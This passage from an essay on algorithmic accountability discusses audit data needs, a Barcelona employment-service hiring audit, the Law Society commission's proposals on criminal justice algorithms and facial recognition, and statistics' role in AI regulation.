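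Its one strong claim about access is that even an expert needs the underlying data to reconstruct a decision. The only work it cites for this is a 2017 paper on a method for explaining neural network classifications, which is not evidence about what auditors need.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to test how much data auditors need. They used records of about 25,800 people released on parole in Georgia and about 221,700 people on low incomes in New York. For each set, they trained an algorithm on 70% of the records, to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance coverage in New York. They kept the other 30% for the audit and repeated the process with 100 random splits. They measured how differently the algorithm treated racial groups using the complete audit data, then withheld or degraded the data and checked whether an auditor would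 reach the same conclusion.

Auditors received no individual records, only the numbers of right and wrong decisions in each group, with random noise added to protect privacy. They could still estimate the gap between groups reliably unless the noise was very strong or the sample small. Such counts can be enough for a legal claim. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts of this kind when it investigated a tax authority algorithm used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

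Individual records let an auditor ask more questions, but they can also mislead. In one test on the parole data, the true gap was seven percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people. With a sample of 1,000, more than 10% of the simulated audits wrongly showed white people as worse off, and with a sample of 500, 25% did. Losing a single important input could also mislead the auditor, and where the gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. The worst results came from synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones so that an organisation can share them without exposing anyone. All four methods of generating them made existing gaps look smaller.

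Olhede and Wolfe's claim is therefore too broad if it covers whether an algorithm treats groups differently. An expert can answer that from a table of counts, if the audited organisation has counted honestly. The simulations do not show why an algorithm refused a particular person, which is closer to what Olhede and Wolfe had in mind. Zaccour and colleagues themselves consider counts insufficient for accountability, because auditors need detailed data to find out how a bias arises.

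*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how hard that can be. It audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. Its data include about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the 0.80 that American regulators use as a sign of possible discrimination. For jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio was 0.79. People aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, were missing from the data. Galdón-Clavell lists data cleaning among the possible reasons,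 so their absence may be an example of the problem that Olhede and Wolfe wanted standards to address.

These results need some caution because the data do not include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of the entries do not record gender. One person can also appear in many entries, so if the tests treat every entry as independent, the differences look more certain than they are. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, a company that carries out such audits. The continuous monitoring that Galdón-Clavell recommends would create more work for companies like it.

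There is still a good argument for monitoring. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Both rates fell as the overall rate dropped from about 18% to 9%, but this explains only part of the change. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. A woman whom the agency passed over in 2017 would therefore learn little about her own case from an audit of the 2022 decisions.

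Even with half a million entries, Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the differences came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the staff. TalentClue's methods for matching and ranking candidates are proprietary, and neither the agency nor the auditors had access to them. The agency kept no record of the search terms its staff used, the profiles the platform left out or the reasons for choosing one candidate over another.

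This supports a broader version of Olhede and Wolfe's claim, in which an expert needs both the data that went into the algorithm and records of how people used it. Under the ACM principle, Barcelona Activa would have to answer a rejected candidate's complaint even though it couldn't tell whether its own staff or TalentClue had caused the problem. It could start recording its staff's searches and reasons without TalentClue, but it would need TalentClue's agreement to inspect the matching, and the best time to demand that was before signing the contract.

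## Standards, regulators and the expertise to oversee algorithms

An agency such as Barcelona Activa could negotiate access to a supplier's software more easily if the law required every public buyer to ask for it. The access would be useful only if someone on its staff could understand what they found. In 2018, Olhede and Wolfe thought that in many areas neither regulation nor good practice had kept pace with technology, and they blamed this lag for swings in public debate between enthusiasm and alarm. They tentatively suggested a few remedies.

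### Standards, ethics boards and bots

Olhede and Wolfe expected different sectors, public and private, to develop their own standards for how much transparency and accountability is acceptable. They write, only about data governance and privacy, that standards "may be a soft approach" if regulation lags behind or proves difficult. Their examples are a 2016 British standard for the ethical design of robots and several projects at the IEEE, an engineers' association.

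A standard of this kind is usually a document that experts and companies agree on and that anyone may adopt. It doesn't need an act of parliament, and a buyer can write it into a contract, but a company with something to hide can decline to adopt it. Olhede and Wolfe suggest that the approach resembles Reed's, and it partly does. Both proceed in small steps, but Reed relies on legal liability, which a company cannot opt out of.

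They also note that companies whose business depends on data were setting up ethics boards, and cite a newspaper report about a new ethics unit at the AI company DeepMind. They write that linking these boards' best practice to an independent body "might help" to ensure fair treatment. They do not say what powers the body would have, but it would presumably need to know what a board had advised and whether the company had followed the advice. They remark elsewhere that companies create these committees to allay public concern, which is a reason to doubt that a board alone could stop a profitable product. In 2019 Google announced an outside ethics council and dissolved it little more than a week later, after protests over its membership.

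Third, Olhede and Wolfe write that it is "easy to imagine" that societies might propose laws requiring algorithms to identify themselves as non-human at the start of any interaction. California passed a law of this kind the following month, for bots that try to influence a purchase or a vote. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest at the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. People who run covert political bots, like those in the journal issue's paper on the Brexit campaign, have strong reasons to disobey such laws, so Olhede and Wolfe's other suggestion, algorithms that detect non-human behaviour, is still needed.

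### The Law Society commission

The Law Society's Technology and the Law Policy Commission, which had Olhede as one of its three commissioners, made much firmer proposals. The other two were Christina Blacklaws, then the society's president, who had also written a paper for Olhede and Wolfe's journal issue, and Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics. Three guest commissioners joined them from the legal charity JUSTICE, Queen Mary University of London and the Financial Times. Michael Veale, a researcher at UCL and the Alan Turing Institute, was the lead author of the commission's report, *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019).

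The commission held four public sessions, interviewed more than 75 experts and read more than 80 written submissions. It began with the whole justice system of England and Wales and then concentrated on criminal justice, because decisions there affect people severely. It considered simple rules written by hand as well as machine learning.

The commission's most basic finding was that nobody had a central record of which police forces used algorithms, or for what. In 2016, researchers asked every force under freedom of information law, and 14% said they used some form of algorithmic analysis for intelligence. The campaign group Liberty sent 90 such requests in 2018 and received 14 positive replies. The commission also found few explicit standards and little openness, and it doubted whether some systems already in use had a clear legal basis.

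The commission made six groups of recommendations, several of which would require new legislation. These contrast clearly with the 2018 article, but the contrast does not show that Olhede changed her mind. The commission was already taking evidence in July 2018, before the article appeared. The article also covers subjects from web search to precision medicine, while the commission dealt with a state that can arrest and imprison people. Finally, the commission does not attribute any of its recommendations to a particular member.

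### A lawful basis declared in advance

The commission wanted every body in the criminal justice system to state, before using an algorithm, which law allows it to do so. Its main example was facial recognition. South Wales Police had been using software from the Japanese company NEC to compare faces in crowds with a list of wanted people. At the 2017 Champions League football final, the system produced 2,632 matches. Only about 80 (3%) were correct, and the matches led to one arrest.

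The Home Office said that such trials were governed by data protection law, a code of practice for surveillance cameras and general human rights principles. None of these deals specifically with facial recognition. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the police may use biometric data without consent only where this is "strictly necessary", and the commission thought it highly unclear whether scanning on this scale could pass that test. The legality of keeping the photographs was also in doubt. In 2012 the High Court had ruled the Metropolitan Police's policy on keeping custody photographs unlawful and had given the force months to change it. In January 2018 the national police database still held about 12.5 million searchable faces. People without a conviction had been able to ask for deletion since February 2017, but a year later only 67 had applied, and 34 had succeeded.

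A declared legal basis gives people something specific to challenge. If a police force says it relies on its power to prevent crime, a court can ask whether scanning an entire crowd is necessary for that. Without such a statement, a person whose face the force has scanned must first work out what its legal argument might be. The police also sometimes relied on consent when they copied the contents of mobile phones, but the commission doubted that a suspect, or even a victim, could freely refuse.

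Liberty and a Cardiff resident, Ed Bridges, were already seeking to challenge South Wales Police in court when the commission reported. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges's favour, holding that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The commission had recommended that public bodies carry out and publish an equality assessment before they use any consequential algorithm, which would have raised the second problem earlier and without a lawsuit. In December 2025, more than five years later, the Home Office was still consulting on a specific legal framework for facial recognition.

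### When an officer signs off

Many of the legal protections for automated decisions apply only to those based "solely" on automated processing. That excludes nearly all decisions in policing, because an officer usually carries out whatever the algorithm suggests. But Michael Barton, then chief constable of Durham, told the commission that staff may lack the confidence and knowledge to override an algorithm. Liberty called the "human in the loop" a flawed notion for similar reasons. The commission wanted Parliament to specify how much human input stops a decision from counting as "solely automated".

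Parliament did so in part with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no *meaningful* human involvement in taking it, and this also applies to law enforcement. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading the file should no longer be enough to avoid the rules, though what counts as meaningful is still open to argument. The definition now covers more decisions, but the act also loosened the restrictions on them. Organisations may take solely automated decisions in many more circumstances than before, provided that they offer safeguards such as human review on request.

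### A register and people to read it

The commission considered individual rights a weak safeguard in criminal justice. A defendant faces a far more powerful opponent, legal aid was dwindling, and many harms fall on a neighbourhood or an ethnic group rather than on one identifiable person. The commission therefore proposed measures to let outsiders oversee the system as a whole.

It called for a national register of the algorithms used in criminal justice. Each entry would describe the system, the data used to train and test it, any audits for discrimination, and the operating procedures staff follow. The register would include algorithms that do not use personal data, such as maps predicting where burglaries will happen. Data protection law may not apply when an officer consults such a map, yet patrols can keep returning to the same streets because the crime they record there feeds into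 the next map.

A journalist or researcher who found a worrying entry could examine the system itself through a secure facility, which the commission thought the British Library might help to run. If they found a problem, a campaign group could complain to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, or go to court on behalf of everyone affected, without having to find a victim willing to sue. The GDPR lets countries allow this, but Britain had not taken up the option.

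One of the commission's cases suggests that publication is not enough. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend within two years, using facts such as age, gender and criminal record. The Ministry of Justice has published the weight of each fact in the model and the model's accuracy for different groups. It is one of the most open systems that Veale describes, yet the commission knew of no civil society group that had analysed it.

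Reading the model's weights would not reveal an important decision, which is where to set the limit for "low risk". The score helps to determine how thorough a report the court receives before sentencing. In 2004, "low risk" meant a score below 31%, and such offenders could be given a quick report. The limit later rose to 41% and in 2007 to 76%, so an offender with a score of 60% counted as low risk in 2007 but would not have in 2004. The limit is not part of the model but would appear in the operating procedures, which is a good argument for the commission's decision to include them in the register.

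The government has adopted only part of this plan. In 2021 it launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe what an algorithm does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. It was voluntary at first, much like the standards Olhede and Wolfe had in mind. In 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments, but not for police forces, whose algorithms had been the commission's main concern. In 2022 a House of Lords committee had called for a compulsory register of algorithms in policing and justice, but the government declined. In 2021 the government had also decided not to let campaign groups complain without a victim's authorisation.

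### Who controls purchased software

South Wales Police could not see inside the software it used. The deputy chief constable said NEC supplied it as a "sealed box". The commission responded that public bodies should never outsource "value-laden" decisions, such as how to define the problem or which errors to tolerate.

Setting the matching threshold in facial recognition is one such decision. In a hypothetical crowd of 50,000 people, 50 are wanted by the police.

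| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people flagged | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Other people flagged | about 500 (1%) | about 50 (0.1%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 8% | about 38% |

Even at the low threshold, the software correctly finds no match for 99% of the people who are not wanted. Most of its matches are still wrong because these people far outnumber those who are wanted. Raising the threshold prevents mistaken matches for about 450 people but causes the software to miss 15 more wanted people. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the 15 have done and what happens to the 450, and a software company has no authority to make that judgment. South Wales Police raised its threshold after the football final. Afterwards, 61% of 18 matches at a small music event were correct, but at a large boxing event still only 9% of 60 were.

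To keep such choices in public hands, the commission proposed a procurement code for algorithms in criminal justice, with a legal duty to follow it and a credible means of enforcement. The software would have to give the buyer as much control as possible, including the ability to amend it. But a code that covered only purchases would miss software supplied for free. The consultancy Accenture, for example, gave the Metropolitan Police free software that scored people for their risk of involvement in knife crime, while Accenture was trying to expand its business in the justice sector.

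The commission also wanted the Information Commissioner to write a code of practice on algorithms in criminal justice. Breaking such a code is not illegal in itself, but courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. It would therefore be more binding than the voluntary standards in the 2018 article but less binding than the procurement duty.

A further requirement was that every system be able to explain each decision to the person affected and its general behaviour to outsiders. The barrister Matthew Lavy had told the commission that requiring every component of decision-making in the justice system to be explainable would rule out most current machine learning. The commission did not directly answer this objection, but it said that the other risk he raised, that people could use explanations to game the system, was real but often overstated. One possible answer to his main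 objection is that the police can do without a system whose decisions nobody can explain. That would be stricter than anything in the 2018 article, though Olhede and Wolfe also thought a parole decision probably calls for more explanation.

### Expertise on both sides

All of these measures need people who can carry them out. The commission called it a myth that the technology is too novel for anyone to assess critically. A team can establish that 97% of matches are wrong, or that patrols keep returning to the same streets, without knowing how the software reached any single result.

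According to the commission, public bodies often lacked people with the necessary technical skills, who were in demand elsewhere and hard to keep. The Information Commissioner's resources had not grown as fast as the job, so the office mostly reacted to problems instead of looking for them. The commission asked for more money for the regulator, joint research with universities, and courses combining technology, law and human rights.

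It also wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, to become independent by law and to report on whether public bodies had enough expertise. Olhede was connected to the idea behind the centre through the Royal Society and British Academy, which in 2017 had called for a body to steward the whole field of data governance. She had been a member of their working group on the subject, according to a speaker biography published in 2020 by AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL. The centre never gained legal independence, and in 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a part of its technology department.

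Olhede thought that her own profession, statistics, was also unprepared to fill the gap in expertise. In *The future of statistics and data science*, Olhede and Wolfe (2018) consider how statistics can best contribute to data science. Many modern data sets concern human behaviour, and they admit that many statisticians have had only limited training in the rules for such data. They expect regulation to extend beyond privacy and data storage to how data may be used. Statisticians would then have to consider the law while designing their methods.

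The data had also become harder to handle, because much of it violates the classical assumption that observations are independent and identically distributed. Olhede and Wolfe warn that statistics must meet these challenges or risk becoming irrelevant to data science and artificial intelligence. The commission's proposed courses would suit both the police, who lacked statisticians, and statisticians, who lacked legal knowledge.

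Olhede had moved to EPFL by the time the commission reported in June 2019. In August 2020 she commented there on Britain's exam grades and the careful work needed to turn principles into code. Her comment concerns the same shortage of skill, but it does not address who should regulate algorithms.

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) has since taken up the cause, publishing a position paper called *AI is Statistics* in March 2026, as Flynn (2026) reports in *How do we highlight the role of statistics in AI?*. Donna Philips, who chairs the society's AI task force, argued that AI systems rest on statistical pattern recognition and that people should develop, evaluate and govern them with statistical rigour. In an interview about a companion paper, *AI Regulation Needs Statistics*, the RSS points out that the output of many AI systems is partly random, so two researchers who use the same model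 may get different results. This problem has become more pressing since 2018. The society wants measures of how stable such results are, and regards developing them as a statistical task.

Olhede and Wolfe had already connected reproducibility with fairness, writing that if results cannot be reproduced, everyone is in some sense potentially treated arbitrarily. If an AI system approves a particular mortgage application in 90% of independent runs, two applicants with identical applications will receive different answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An auditor could measure this by submitting the same application repeatedly, but a regulator would have to decide how much disagreement to allow.
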